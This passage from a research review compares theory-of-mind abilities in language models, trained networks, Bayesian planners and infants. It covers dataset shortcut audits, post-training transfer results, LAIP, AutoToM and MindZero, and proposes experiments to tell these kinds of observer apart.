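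Belief and reality have separate routers. Using one in place of the other had at most 16% of the normal effect in the main tests. When Steele and colleagues removed the belief router from OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on questions about Anna's belief fell from 96% to 0%. Removing the reality router reduced accuracy on questions about the real cup from 100% to 2%. These removal results are stronger evidence than copying alone because they show that the model needs these components during normal processing.

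This arrangement should transfer well to new things to believe and new ways of describing belief. Replacing colours with materials made little difference to the slot, and in one model a router fitted to "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced". The arrangement is less likely to transfer unchanged to nested beliefs. In a preliminary test on a single model, a belief about someone else's belief used the same slot but needed its own router.

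When the text doesn't state a belief, the model has to infer it from what the character saw. In another set of texts, Anna paints a cup blue and Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Swapping the painter Carol sees changed the model's answer about her belief in about 99% of cases. But these texts state who saw what. In the transparent container story, the model fails at an earlier step, when it has to infer what the character sees and recognises. A model could therefore have both mechanisms that Steele and colleagues found and still fail Ullman's test.

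### Children and language models on the same tests

Kosinski compared GPT-4 with six-year-olds, but the children's results came from earlier studies with different tasks. Van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) made a more direct comparison in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, giving similar tests to 11 models and to Dutch and international schoolchildren. The 37 children aged seven and eight took two versions of the Sally-Anne test and read stories involving lies, sarcasm and bluffs. Another 36 children, aged nine and ten, answered questions about longer stories with several layers of belief and intention.

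Most of the larger models scored above the children on the basic Sally-Anne test. Only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored above them on the version with nested beliefs, which asks where Sally thinks Anne has gone to buy ice cream. The researchers also gave the models two rewritten versions of each test, one with new names and objects and one with a completely new scenario. Keller and Eisenmann note that models that succeeded on the original nested test did not always succeed on its rewritten versions.

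The scoring probably underestimated the children. Two of the three points for each question depended on explaining the answer, and the younger children had to type their explanations. A seven-year-old may understand why Sally is mistaken but not explain it clearly in writing.

When de Haan and colleagues repeated the tests with newer models, GPT-5 made only one partial mistake. Models now outperform the children on these tests, so the scores are too close to perfect to show much about how the models differ. De Haan and colleagues did not test children on their altered stories, so it is unclear how a seven-year-old would answer the question about Adu's flower.

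Comparing which tests are hard for models and for children may be more useful than comparing total scores. *CogToM* (2026) orders its tasks by when children usually master them. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on a late task about hidden emotions but only 62% on the See-Know Task, which children usually master early. As its name suggests, that task concerns the link between seeing something and knowing it, and GPT-4 got the same link wrong with the transparent container.

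Small models sometimes make three-year-olds' typical mistake too. Steele and colleagues asked a three-billion-parameter model questions about nested beliefs, with two possible colours as answers. It was right 28% of the time, well below chance, because it tended to give the true colour. The larger models' trouble with See-Know has no parallel in children, who learn about seeing by looking at things and watching where others look. Writers rarely mention that someone standing in front of an object can see it, so a model that learns from text may get less practice with seeing than with feelings, which stories describe at length.

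## More training or explicit inference as ways to improve transfer

Language models can fail on an unfamiliar story because they get a single step wrong, such as working out what a character can see. Researchers have tried two remedies. One is further training (post-training) on questions about what characters think and want. The other uses the language model, without further training, as part of Bayesian inverse planning. The model generates guesses about what an actor might want and estimates how likely each action would be under each guess. A fixed calculation then uses these estimates to infer what the actor wants.

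### Auditing the training stories

Post-training can teach a model to reason about minds only if the model can't get the right answers in an easier way. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* describes an audit of eight popular datasets. The researchers showed a language model some questions with their answers and asked it to propose simple rules. They turned each rule into a short program and ran it on other questions from the same dataset. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points. They also measured how well surface features, such as the length of an answer option, predicted the right answer.

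The datasets ExploreToM, FANToM, ToMi and Hi-ToM failed the audit. In ExploreToM, a program that names the only room in the story, or the container mentioned last, is right 87% of the time. In Hi-ToM, a single rule based on where the object was when a particular character left correctly answers 95% of all questions and 99% of those with three or four levels of belief.

This definition of a shortcut covers more than cues unrelated to the actor's mind. One of the rules for ToMi is to answer with the last container when asked where the apple "really" is. That is the correct way to answer a question about reality, although such questions can't teach a model about beliefs. A dataset that passes the audit may also contain rules that nobody found, since the researchers estimate that language models discover about 80% of simple shortcuts.

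The researchers did not repair the four datasets. For their main experiments, they trained on the other four: OpenToM (stories), ToMATO (conversations), and MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM (both video with text).

### How much accuracy survives a shift

The main experiments used versions of Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote several answers to each question, each with its reasoning, and a program scored them on their layout and final answer. Training then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning made sense. For comparison, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to give the correct answer directly.

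The tests covered three kinds of shift. In the first, the model trained on questions with one level of belief and was tested on questions with two. In the second, the setting changed, for example from an apartment to a medieval castle. In the third, the model trained on OpenToM and was tested on a different dataset.

| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
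| OpenToM, one level (trained) | 50.7% | 93.0% | 95.0% |
| OpenToM, two levels (new) | 45.7% | 65.3% | 74.3% |
| ToMATO, one level (trained) | 73.0% | 88.1% | 89.3% |
| ToMATO, two levels (new) | 62.2% | 81.7% | 84.8% |
| MMToM-QA, apartment (trained) | 45.0% | 74.3% | 83.3% |
| MMToM-QA, five new settings | 47.8% | 67.0% | 80.9% |
| OpenToM, household (trained) | 46.4% | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| OpenToM, three new settings | 46.3% | 76.0% | 88.2% |
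| Trained on OpenToM, tested on ToMATO | 67.5% | 56.8% | 70.4% |
| Trained on OpenToM, tested on ExploreToM | 62.0% | 63.5% | 71.0% |

(The paper prints 69.0% for supervised fine-tuning in the five new MMToM-QA settings, but the five scores average 67.0%, which also matches the drop it reports.)

Reinforcement learning did better than supervised fine-tuning under all three shifts, most clearly when the setting changed, though that was the mildest shift. For the new OpenToM settings, GPT-5 moved the stories to a hospital, a museum and an airport without changing their logic, so the trained model could apply exactly what it had learned.

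When training included questions about both one and two levels of belief, reinforcement learning reached 87.7% on OpenToM's two-level questions and supervised fine-tuning reached 77.3%. Leaving the two-level questions out of training lowered accuracy by about the same amount for both methods, 13 points for reinforcement learning and 12 for fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning therefore produced a more accurate model, but one that depended about as much on having seen the deeper questions. Even so, training on one level gave it about two-thirds of the improvement that training on both gave. This is much better evidence of transfer than the result from Wang and Wang's small network, because the audit found no easy rule for OpenToM.

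Transfer to another dataset was much weaker. Direct training on ToMATO raised accuracy from 67.5% to 90.0%, while training on OpenToM added only 2.9 points. The model gained nine points on ExploreToM, but that dataset failed the audit, so the model may have improved by using one of the dataset's shortcuts more often. Its score of 71% is still well below the 87% that the two simple rules achieve.

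The researchers also changed single details that reverse the right answer, such as "likes" to "dislikes". These changes lowered accuracy on OpenToM from 89.1% to 81.2% after reinforcement learning, and from 83.1% to 66.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Like Ullman's changes, they are small and alter the answer, but they don't test the same steps of reasoning.

Written reasoning seems to explain much of the advantage. When the researchers used reinforcement learning but told the model to answer without reasoning, it scored 78.7% on OpenToM, below supervised fine-tuning. The untrained model's score rose from 46.4% to 74.7% when it could read the trained model's reasoning with the final answer removed. The researchers did not try supervised fine-tuning on examples of good reasoning, so it is unclear whether the model needed reinforcement learning or just practice at reasoning about such stories.

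### When training on one benchmark doesn't help with another

*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) reached a much more negative conclusion with the same seven-billion-parameter model. Sarangi and Salam trained the model with reinforcement learning on Hi-ToM, FANToM, ExploreToM and every combination of the three, and held out OpenToM for testing.

| Trained on | Hi-ToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM (held out) |
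|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but asked to reason | 44.4% | 27.0% | 57.5% | 59.2% |
| Hi-ToM | 82.9% | 18.5% | 56.9% | 59.9% |
| FANToM | 41.7% | 91.5% | 54.4% | 59.9% |
| ExploreToM | 37.1% | 14.5% | 85.1% | 60.0% |
| All three | 81.2% | 92.0% | 81.1% | 59.4% |

Each model improved greatly on the datasets it trained on but hardly at all on OpenToM. Changing the form of the question was enough to prevent transfer, even when the conversations were of the same kind. The model trained on FANToM's questions about individual characters' beliefs became slightly worse at listing every character who knew something.

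The model may have partly learned the Hi-ToM shortcut instead of how to reason about nested beliefs. After training on questions with one to three levels of belief, it scored 73.3% on one-level Hi-ToM questions, 77.5% on two, 86.7% on three and 94.2% on four, which was not in its training data. Reasoning about nested beliefs should get harder with each level, whereas the shortcut works best on the deepest questions. Training on four-level questions alone reduced accuracy on one-level questions from 65.8% to 35.0%.

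Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did find transfer in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (also known as ToM-RL). They trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on Hi-ToM-style stories and ExploreToM, and also tested them on ToMi. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ToMi rose from 54.7% to 74.0% with reinforcement learning and to 80.9% with supervised fine-tuning. The model also transferred from bare lists of events in ExploreToM to fully written stories, where reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 45.4% to 74.8%.

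These tests keep many of the features that a shortcut could rely on. ToMi and Hi-ToM both describe people entering and leaving rooms and moving objects between containers, and the fuller ExploreToM stories keep the same events and answers. Even the smallest model improved from 23.8% to 85.8% on unfamiliar four-level questions, a gain that is hard to attribute to a sudden mastery of nested beliefs. Models with three billion parameters or fewer also began to write much shorter answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers became 88% shorter while its accuracy on Hi-ToM nearly doubled. Lu and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks may not require step-by-step reasoning about beliefs.

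### Model size, reward or data

Model size can't explain why Sarangi and Salam found little transfer and *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* found more, because both used the same model. Size did affect how much reasoning the models in the ToM-RL study wrote, but a three-billion-parameter model in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* still improved from 40.6% to 83.0% on OpenToM and did best when it wrote out its reasoning. The reward probably doesn't explain the difference either. All three studies rewarded a correct final answer and the required layout. The layout counted for a tenth as much as the answer in Sarangi and Salam's study, half as much in the ToM-RL study and equally in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*. But once a model reliably uses the layout, it earns that part of the reward for every answer, so the layout reward has little further effect on what it learns.

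Differences in training data are the most likely reason the studies' results differ. In one study, training on ExploreToM barely changed accuracy on OpenToM (59.2% to 60.0%), while in another, training on OpenToM raised accuracy on ExploreToM from 62.0% to 71.0%. Shortcut-prone data harmed transfer in both studies. Training on ExploreToM reduced the seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Hi-ToM from 44.4% to 37.1% in one and from 43.6% to 35.3% in the other.

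The evidence isn't conclusive, because the studies differed in other ways. The OpenToM training used about 2,800 examples, compared with 900 per dataset for Sarangi and Salam. Its learning rate was also 40 times as high, so each update could change the model much more. Settling the question would require training on both kinds of data with identical settings and using the same held-out tests. If the data are the cause, more examples from Hi-ToM would mostly teach a model Hi-ToM's rule more thoroughly.

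### A language model inside inverse planning

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) uses a language model as one part of a Bayesian observer instead of teaching the model to reason better. In this method, called LAIP, the language model replaces the list of goals and the planner that a researcher would otherwise supply.

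1. The language model lists possible preferences, and each receives a starting probability.
2. At each step, the program tells the language model where the actor is, what it can see and where it can go.
3. For each possible preference, the language model estimates how likely the actor would be to choose each action.
4. When the actor moves, the program uses these estimates and Bayes' rule to update the probability of each preference.

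Their main example adapts Baker and colleagues' food trucks. An actor walks past a Chinese restaurant it can see is open, discovers that a Japanese restaurant further on is closed, and turns back to eat Chinese food. An observer that considers only the final choice will conclude that the actor likes Chinese food best.

Suppose the language model has proposed three equally likely explanations: the actor likes Japanese food best and Chinese second, it prefers Chinese food, or it is wandering at random. Suppose it also estimates the probability of walking past the Chinese restaurant as 0.9, 0.05 and 0.5 under these explanations, and the probability of turning back as 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. Multiplying the two probabilities for each explanation gives 0.81, 0.045 and 0.25, which rescale to the first row of the table. The other rows change one thing at a time.

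| Case | Prefers Japanese | Prefers Chinese | Wandering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese restaurant closed | 73% | 4% | 23% |
| Japanese restaurant open, so a Japanese-food lover turns back with probability 0.05 | 13% | 13% | 74% |
| Closed, but the language model overlooks this and still estimates 0.05 | 13% | 13% | 74% |
| Closed, but the language model never proposed "prefers Japanese" | – | 15% | 85% |

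The calculation is correct in every row. In the third row, a wrong likelihood produces the answer for a different situation. In the fourth, a missing hypothesis makes the observer more confident than it was with the full list of hypotheses, because the remaining probabilities must still add up to one.

In the actual experiment, GPT-4o proposed 20 explanations, each with a starting probability of 5%. After the actor turned back from the closed Japanese restaurant, LAIP gave 48.4% to the correct explanation, that the actor preferred Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when estimating the probabilities directly. When the restaurant was open and the actor still turned back, LAIP gave the same explanation only 0.3%, so its estimate depended on what the actor found out as well as on the route.

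### Which errors Bayesian inference repairs

In their second experiment, Gelpí and colleagues gave seven language models the same list of explanations and ten routes, then compared the results with those of a hand-written Bayesian observer. The table shows the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Language model | Answers directly | Estimates likelihoods and does the arithmetic | Estimates likelihoods, program does the arithmetic |
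|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.10 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| LLaMA 3-70B | −0.10 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 | – | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| Mixtral | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.62 |
| LLaMA 3-8B | −0.11 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The procedure corrects how language models combine evidence. Even GPT-4o had trouble when it had to answer directly, but it did very well once it considered each explanation separately. The weaker models also needed the program to do the arithmetic. Every model used the same explanations and exact arithmetic, so LLaMA 3-8B's remaining gap must come mainly from its estimates of what the actor would do.

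False beliefs are a harder test of those estimates. On questions from MMToM-QA about what a person in an apartment is looking for, GPT-4 scored 34.0% alone and 67.5% with LAIP. Much of this gain came from questions in which the person's belief had been updated, where accuracy rose from 2.7% to 80.4%. When the person had a false belief, accuracy rose only from 42.7% to 46.6%, still below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. People scored 76.7% on these questions. Answering them requires judging how a mistaken person would act, which LAIP leaves to the language model.

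LAIP is also limited by gaps in the language model. In the restaurant task, GPT-4o was prompted to consider the actor's first, second and third favourite foods when generating hypotheses, which made the right explanation easy to propose. A more open test used a fictional character, Alice, who chose what to eat on four occasions. On three of them, illness or a lack of options limited her choice. LAIP gave a combined probability of 37.1% to the two foods she actually liked, Thai and Indian, compared with 4.7% for GPT-4o alone. But Alice chose Thai food only once and never chose Indian. LAIP also gave 14.5% to Mexican food, so it was better at discounting forced choices than at identifying what she liked.

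The ten restaurant routes all use the same map and prompt, so they test changes in behaviour more than changes in situation. MMToM-QA and the story about Alice are broader tests, but neither compares LAIP's accuracy in familiar and unfamiliar situations, as the post-training studies do for their own models.

### Letting the language model choose what to infer

LAIP's designers decided in advance that the observer should infer preferences. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) leaves this decision to the language model too. The system starts with the few mental states that seem necessary to answer a question. If the resulting probabilities are too uncertain, it adds another mental state, such as a goal or a belief, or looks further back in the story. It keeps an added mental state if the gain in certainty exceeds a small penalty for the extra complexity.

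In one story, Kavya is a florist who sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her noticing, and she starts to arrange a bouquet with them. AutoToM first models only the actual state of the roses, what Kavya observes and what she believes, and gives a probability of 0.50 to her believing the roses are fresh. It then adds her goal of making a beautiful bouquet and her action of arranging the flowers. Somebody with that goal wouldn't use roses she knew were damaged, so the probability rises to 0.97.

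Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five benchmarks with GPT-4o as its language model. Average accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone and 82.7% when the researchers specified the relevant mental states by hand. On Hi-ToM questions with four levels of belief, accuracy rose from 25% to 55%. A version that used the same set of mental states for every question did well on MMToM-QA (79.8%) but scored only 50.8% on MuMA-ToM, 31 points below the full system. Adapting the set of mental states to the question therefore mattered most when the type of problem changed.

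The researchers report that AutoToM still proposes irrelevant hypotheses, misjudges likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar, and sometimes fails to add a relevant mental state. Searching for a more certain answer can't reliably catch these errors. In the restaurant example, the list without the right explanation gave a more certain answer than the full list, so it would have looked better by this standard. The extra steps can also cause errors on easy questions. GPT-4o correctly answered every ToMi question about where an object really was, but AutoToM got 7% of them wrong.

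AutoToM might help with transparent containers because it can estimate what a character observes as a separate step. But the language model would still have to infer that the character could see the contents, which is the step GPT-4 got wrong in Pi and colleagues' stories. If it didn't, the error would affect the rest of AutoToM's calculation.

AutoToM has no training distribution, since it leaves the language model unchanged, but its developers compared versions of the system on the same five benchmarks they used for the main results. OpenToM wasn't one of them. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* tested AutoToM on OpenToM with the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, and accuracy rose from 46.4% to 56.9%. On MMToM-QA, AutoToM added 12 points for a model of this size and 31.5 points for GPT-4o, so the method seems to need a capable language model to reach its best results.

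### Training a model to make Bayesian inferences

The two remedies can work together. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a small language model to propose possible goals and give each a probability. No one tells it which goal is right. A planner or another language model checks how well the proposed goals explain the actions, and the reward is

R = Σ qᵢ log[P(actions | goalᵢ) × P(goalᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

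where qᵢ is the probability the model gives to goal i. For a given list of different goals, the highest reward comes from setting each qᵢ in proportion to P(actions | goalᵢ) × P(goalᵢ), which is Bayes' rule. The reward at that point is the logarithm of the sum of these products, so it also increases when the model adds a goal that explains the actions well. In the restaurant example, adding "prefers Japanese" to the list that lacked it would raise the best possible reward by about 1.3. Training therefore gives the model a reason to look for missing hypotheses, which LAIP's calculation does not.

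The household experiments tested whether a helper could work out what someone was doing early enough to help, for example by fetching plates while they set the table. Training and testing used different apartments. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model sped up the task by 2.3% before this training and by 19.1% afterwards, about the same as the much larger Gemini-3-Flash (17.7%). When it was trained without the second term in the reward, which discourages settling on one goal too early, the speedup was only 5.2%.

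Zhang and colleagues then replaced the simulated person with 12 human participants. The trained model made them 19.7% faster, compared with 2.6% for the same model before training. This tested a shift to a new type of actor, which neither LAIP nor the other post-training studies did in this way. The shift was limited, because the participants carried out household tasks from the test set and the training had assumed a fixed list of goal types. A wrong likelihood is also still a problem, because in the household experiments another language model scores how well a goal explains the actions, and MindZero can learn that model's mistakes.

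### The shifts each method has handled

| Shift | Reinforcement learning on audited data | AutoToM, without training | MindZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| New setting or layout | Accuracy fell by 1 to 2 points | No comparison with a familiar setting | 19.1% speedup in new apartments |
| Deeper nesting of beliefs | 45.7% to 74.3% on two levels | 25% to 55% on four levels | Does not model nested beliefs |
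| Different dataset | Gains of 3 and 9 points | Gains of 4.5 to 31.5 points with GPT-4o | Not tested |
| New type of actor | Not tested | Not tested | 19.7% speedup with real people |

These figures come from different tasks and language models, so most of them can't be compared directly. The closest comparison is on OpenToM's two-level questions, where AutoToM and reinforcement learning used the same seven-billion-parameter model. AutoToM scored 57.3%, and reinforcement learning scored 74.3% after training only on one-level questions. However, only the reinforcement learning model had been trained on OpenToM's style of story.

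Post-training is the better choice when the new situations keep the format and logic of the training stories, provided those stories don't reward shortcuts. Explicit inference has worked better across different kinds of question, at least with a strong language model, but AutoToM calls that model about 30 times per question. Nobody has compared the two methods directly on a single unfamiliar dataset such as ToMATO. Post-training brought only a small gain there, so explicit inference could do much better.

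## Experiments that would tell the three kinds of observer apart

BIB comes closest to a direct comparison of infants, trained networks and a Bayesian model, because researchers have tested all three on the same tasks. But the three differed in their input (video or exact positions), their background (eleven months of ordinary life, 28,000 training episodes or programmed knowledge) and the measure of surprise.

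Researchers could remove most of these differences between the two machine observers by giving both the same list of objects and positions, the same rules of movement and the same training episodes. The network would learn from the episodes, and the planner would use them to set its priors. Infants can't read a list of positions, so they need extra trials to check whether they can tell the objects apart and track each one.

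In *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas*, Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2021) reviewed 21 tasks from research on animals and children. They planned to rebuild them as a testbed in one gridworld, with the original control conditions, so that people and machines could take the same tests. They also listed the abilities each task seems to require. The Sally-Anne test requires memory and an understanding of desires, sight and false beliefs, so an observer that fails it should also take tasks that require fewer of these abilities. For unfamiliar objects such as translucent glass, they suggested using one training set that includes the object and one that doesn't.

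### Training networks on what infants see

Training on head-camera recordings can bring a network's experience closer to an infant's. The SAYCam collection has 472 hours of video from three children aged 6 to 32 months, who each wore a camera for up to two hours a week. BabyView is larger. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) used a version with 868 hours from 34 children, which they estimate equals about three months of waking life.

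Results so far concern physics rather than actors' goals, and they conflict. Su, LeGris and colleagues (*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, 2025) trained V-JEPA on SAYCam and tested it on possible and impossible events, using a violation-of-expectation test. It scored 50% (chance), while people score 96%. A larger version trained on over a million hours of video scored only 52%, so the test was too hard for these models to show whether training on a child's video is better or worse than training on other video.

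Aw and colleagues trained a different network on BabyView. It sees one frame and a tenth of a second frame, taken up to 0.45 seconds later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. It scored close to 100% on most parts of a test in which a hand moves objects, but V-JEPA2 trained on the same recordings did not. The test is lenient, because a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the true second frame than the first frame is. The test also requires no memory beyond a single frame, whereas a network needs a longer memory to learn from eight clips which toy an actor prefers.

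Several controls from this research would be useful for theory of mind. Aw and colleagues trained one network on 132 hours from a single child and another on a random 132 hours from the whole collection, which separates the variety of experience from its amount. The single-child network did about as well as the full one on most tasks. *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024) compares a network trained on one SAYCam child with one trained on the same amount of internet video. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) builds separate training sets for the three children, so researchers could train one network per child and see how much the results depend on the child. Ego4D, which contains 2,550 hours of adults' head-camera video according to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), could show whether a baby's viewpoint matters.

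The match would still be rough. If SAYCam's recordings are spread evenly over the children's ages, only about 90 hours come from before 11 months, the age of the infants who took BIB. Selecting useful clips shrinks the data further. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) kept 138 of SAYCam's 478 hours after filtering for clear speech that matched the picture. Video also leaves out what infants do and feel. Su and colleagues suspect that children learn physics partly by relating their own movements to what they see, and point out that BabyView includes motion-sensor data. Infants' own actions also matter for understanding goals, since three-month-olds who had used sticky mittens understood reaching better than those who had only watched.

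A network trained this way could be tested on BIB without training on any of BIB's background episodes. If its predictions followed the object after the swap, ordinary visual experience would be enough to learn that expectation. A failure would be less informative, because the network might have lacked touch, action, more hours of experience or a built-in bias.

### Predictions and what would refute them

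The theory and the experiments so far suggest different generalisation profiles for the three kinds of observer.

| What changes | Trained network | Bayesian planner | Infants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layout | Gets worse with distance from the training layouts | Stays level | Still expect efficient paths |
| Object and place come apart | Follows whichever cue training favoured | Follows whichever is on its list of goals | Follow the object |
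| Training covers a wider range, at constant size | Improves | Stays level, unless the examples set its prior | Unknown |
| The actor has a systematic bias | Improves once training includes similar actors | Makes confident errors | Unknown |
| The physics is unfamiliar | Improves once training includes it | Makes confident errors until the modeller corrects it | Need to see what the action achieves |
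| A new individual appears | Depends on whether individuals changed in training | Returns to its prior | Often carry nothing over |

The last entry for infants rests partly on *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*. Infants looked longer when a character helped another that it had previously hindered, with an effect of 0.45 standard deviations. When the character in need was new, the effect was 0.001, and the difference between the two experiments was statistically significant. Infants seem to have inferred something about the original pair that they didn't extend to a third character.

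Each prediction could turn out to be wrong.

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Networks get worse with distance from training | Narrowly trained networks do as well on distant tests as on near ones, whatever their random starting weights |
| Networks improve with variety | A wider range of examples leaves held-out scores unchanged, although the networks learned their training sets equally well |
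| Planners stay level while their assumptions hold | Accuracy falls when only the map changes |
| Planners make confident errors when their assumptions fail | Their predictions move towards 50% as unexpected behaviour accumulates |
| Infants carry over goals and efficiency | A large sample looks equally at both outcomes, despite passing the checks on memory and attention |
| Infants don't carry over every inference | Infants transfer in every condition once the conditions are equally demanding |

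The prediction of confident errors applies only to a planner with a fixed efficiency β. A planner that estimates β, as HBToM does, may treat a systematic bias as noise and make less confident predictions instead. An experiment therefore has to test both versions, or a result that depends on the planner will look like a result about Bayesian inference in general.

### Comparing errors instead of averages

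Two observers with the same average can reason quite differently. Suppose each gets 80 of 100 clip pairs right. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on about 68 pairs, both being right on 64 and both wrong on four. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) measures how far the real agreement differs from this with a statistic called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

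If the two observers fail on the same 20 pairs, they agree on all 100 and κ is 1. If their failures don't overlap, they agree on only 60 and κ is (0.60 − 0.68)/0.32, or −0.25. When both observers are highly accurate, the few trials they get wrong are the most informative about how they work, because almost any good method gets the easy cases right.

κ works well for networks and planners because they can judge thousands of pairs. One infant's look at one clip is too noisy for κ, so researchers have to compare averages for each condition. Even these averages are uncertain, because with 48 infants the standardised difference in a condition has a standard error of about 0.14, and most of the differences on BIB were between 0 and 0.4. Before testing how well a model predicts infants, researchers should split the infants into two groups and check how well one predicts the other. If a model predicts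 one group about as well as the other group does, there is little left for it to explain.

Comparisons also need a baseline that gives every event the same surprise score. Without it, a poor match looks like partial success. However, BIB's infant study showed that such a baseline can beat a model just because infants' average reactions are small. One solution is to multiply all of a model's surprise scores by a single number to match the infants' scale, then check whether they are closer to the infants' reactions than the baseline's scores are.

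BIB's six infant results show the difference this makes. After rescaling, a model that gives the "wrong" outcome the same higher surprise score in all six tasks has a squared distance from the infants 20% smaller than the baseline's. A model that does so in only two tasks, the object swap and the needless detour, reduces the distance by 66%, although its accuracy is far lower. The second model's closer fit is expected, because those are the two tasks that infants passed. In a real test, researchers would fix the model in advance and estimate the scale from other infants.

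### Four designs and how much of each exists

Researchers have already carried out parts of the four designs below. The rest are proposals that combine those parts.

| Design | Already done | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate object from place | The object swap with infants, networks and HBToM | Varying how much evidence separates the two, and adding places to the planner's goals |
| Widen the training range | Stepwise experiments on predicting numbers | The same steps with actors' preferences |
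| Give the actor a bias or unfamiliar physics | Simulations of planners with wrong assumptions | One test for planners, networks and people |
| Move an inefficient actor to a new layout | Separate infant studies with conflicting results, and BIB | Both kinds of layout change in one experiment |

### Separating object from place

The proposed version of the swap test has three sets of eight familiarisation clips. In the first set, the toys never move. In the second, they swap places in two clips and the actor follows the ball. In the third, they swap places in four clips and the actor always goes left. The test clip shows the toys in swapped positions, and the actor goes either to the ball or to the left.

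One version of the planner has only objects on its list of goals, and the other has both objects and places. Some networks train on episodes in which object and place always coincide, and others on a mixture of actors that seek objects and actors that seek places. If each choice counts as much as one step in the corridor example (0.88 against 0.12), the expected results are as follows.

| Observer | Toys never move | Actor follows the ball twice | Actor always goes left |
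|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with objects only | Ball | Ball | No preference |
| Planner with objects and places | Undecided | Ball (98%) | Left (over 99%) |
| Network, object and place always coincide | Ball or left, depending on the network | Probably the same | Probably the same |
| Network, mixed actors | Undecided | Ball | Left |
| Infants, if they assume that goals are objects | Ball | Ball | Unknown |

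The condition in which the actor always goes left is the most useful one for testing infants. If infants learn to expect the actor to go left, their bias towards objects can be overridden by evidence. If they never learn this, they resemble the planner that can't represent places as goals. The design can't distinguish a well-trained network from a Bayesian model whose prior matches the mixture of actors in the network's training data, because in theory the two should make the same predictions.

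The main objection is that the three sets of clips aren't equally easy to follow. An infant has to keep track of toys that move, and might mistake a changed scene for a different place. A control group could see clips in which something irrelevant, such as the colour of the floor, changes just as often. A separate trial should check that infants notice when one toy replaces the other, and the networks need an equivalent check. Without these checks, an observer that has confused the ball with the bear will seem to have no theory about either toy.

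### Widening the training range in steps

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) provides a template. The networks were given up to 50 pairs of inputs and outputs and had to infer the rule that linked them. Each rule corresponds to an arrow in ten dimensions. The arrows for the training rules all lay within a set angle of one central arrow, and the researchers widened that angle in steps of 15 degrees, up to 180, which includes every direction.

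Networks trained on angles below about 120 degrees did well on rules within the training range and worse on others. When the training range extended past 120 degrees, they did about equally well on every rule, including those they had never trained on. Adding noise moved this threshold to about 135 degrees. An exact Bayesian whose prior is the training range can't generalise to rules outside it, because it gives them zero probability. The widely trained networks therefore succeeded on those rules by departing from the Bayesian solution that such networks often approximate.

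Related work suggests that the effect isn't limited to one measure of variety. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) varied the number of training tasks instead of their range. Below a threshold (around 2,900 tasks in one experiment), the network acted like a Bayesian estimator whose prior included only the training tasks. Above the threshold, it could solve new tasks. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that variety can allow a network to generalise to tasks that had zero probability in training.

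Actors' preferences could replace the arrows. Suppose objects differ in size, brightness and roundness, and each actor gives each feature a positive or negative weight. The three weights form a vector, and the angle between two actors' vectors measures how different their tastes are. An actor that likes big, bright, round things is 180 degrees from one that likes small, dark, angular things. Every network would train on 28,000 episodes, as in BIB, but the range of tastes in training would grow in twelve steps. Each step would have about ten networks with different random initialisations. All the networks would take the same test, which would include actors from the full range of tastes.

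In this setup, we can calculate exactly how often a Bayesian with the training range as its prior will be wrong. If an actor's taste is 150 degrees from the centre, then after many choices the Bayesian settles on the closest taste it considers possible, at the edge of the range. If the differences between objects are equally likely to point in any direction, its share of wrong predictions is the angle in degrees between that edge and the actor's taste, divided by 180.

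| Training range | Angle from the edge to the actor's taste | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 60 degrees | 90 degrees | 50% |
| 90 degrees | 60 degrees | 33% |
| 120 degrees | 30 degrees | 17% |
| 150 degrees or more | 0 degrees | 0% |

A network that follows these numbers is behaving like that Bayesian. A network whose errors disappear before the range reaches 150 degrees has learned something more general. A Bayesian with a prior over all tastes should do equally well at every step.

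If the training set stays the same size, a wider range of tastes leaves fewer examples of each, and a network might do badly for that reason alone. Goddard and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by varying the range and the number of tasks separately, which took 480 networks. Within their training range, the narrowly trained networks in that study learned better from a few examples than a standard general method did. An observer with only eight clips to learn from might therefore do better with narrow assumptions than with broad ones, provided the narrow ones are right.

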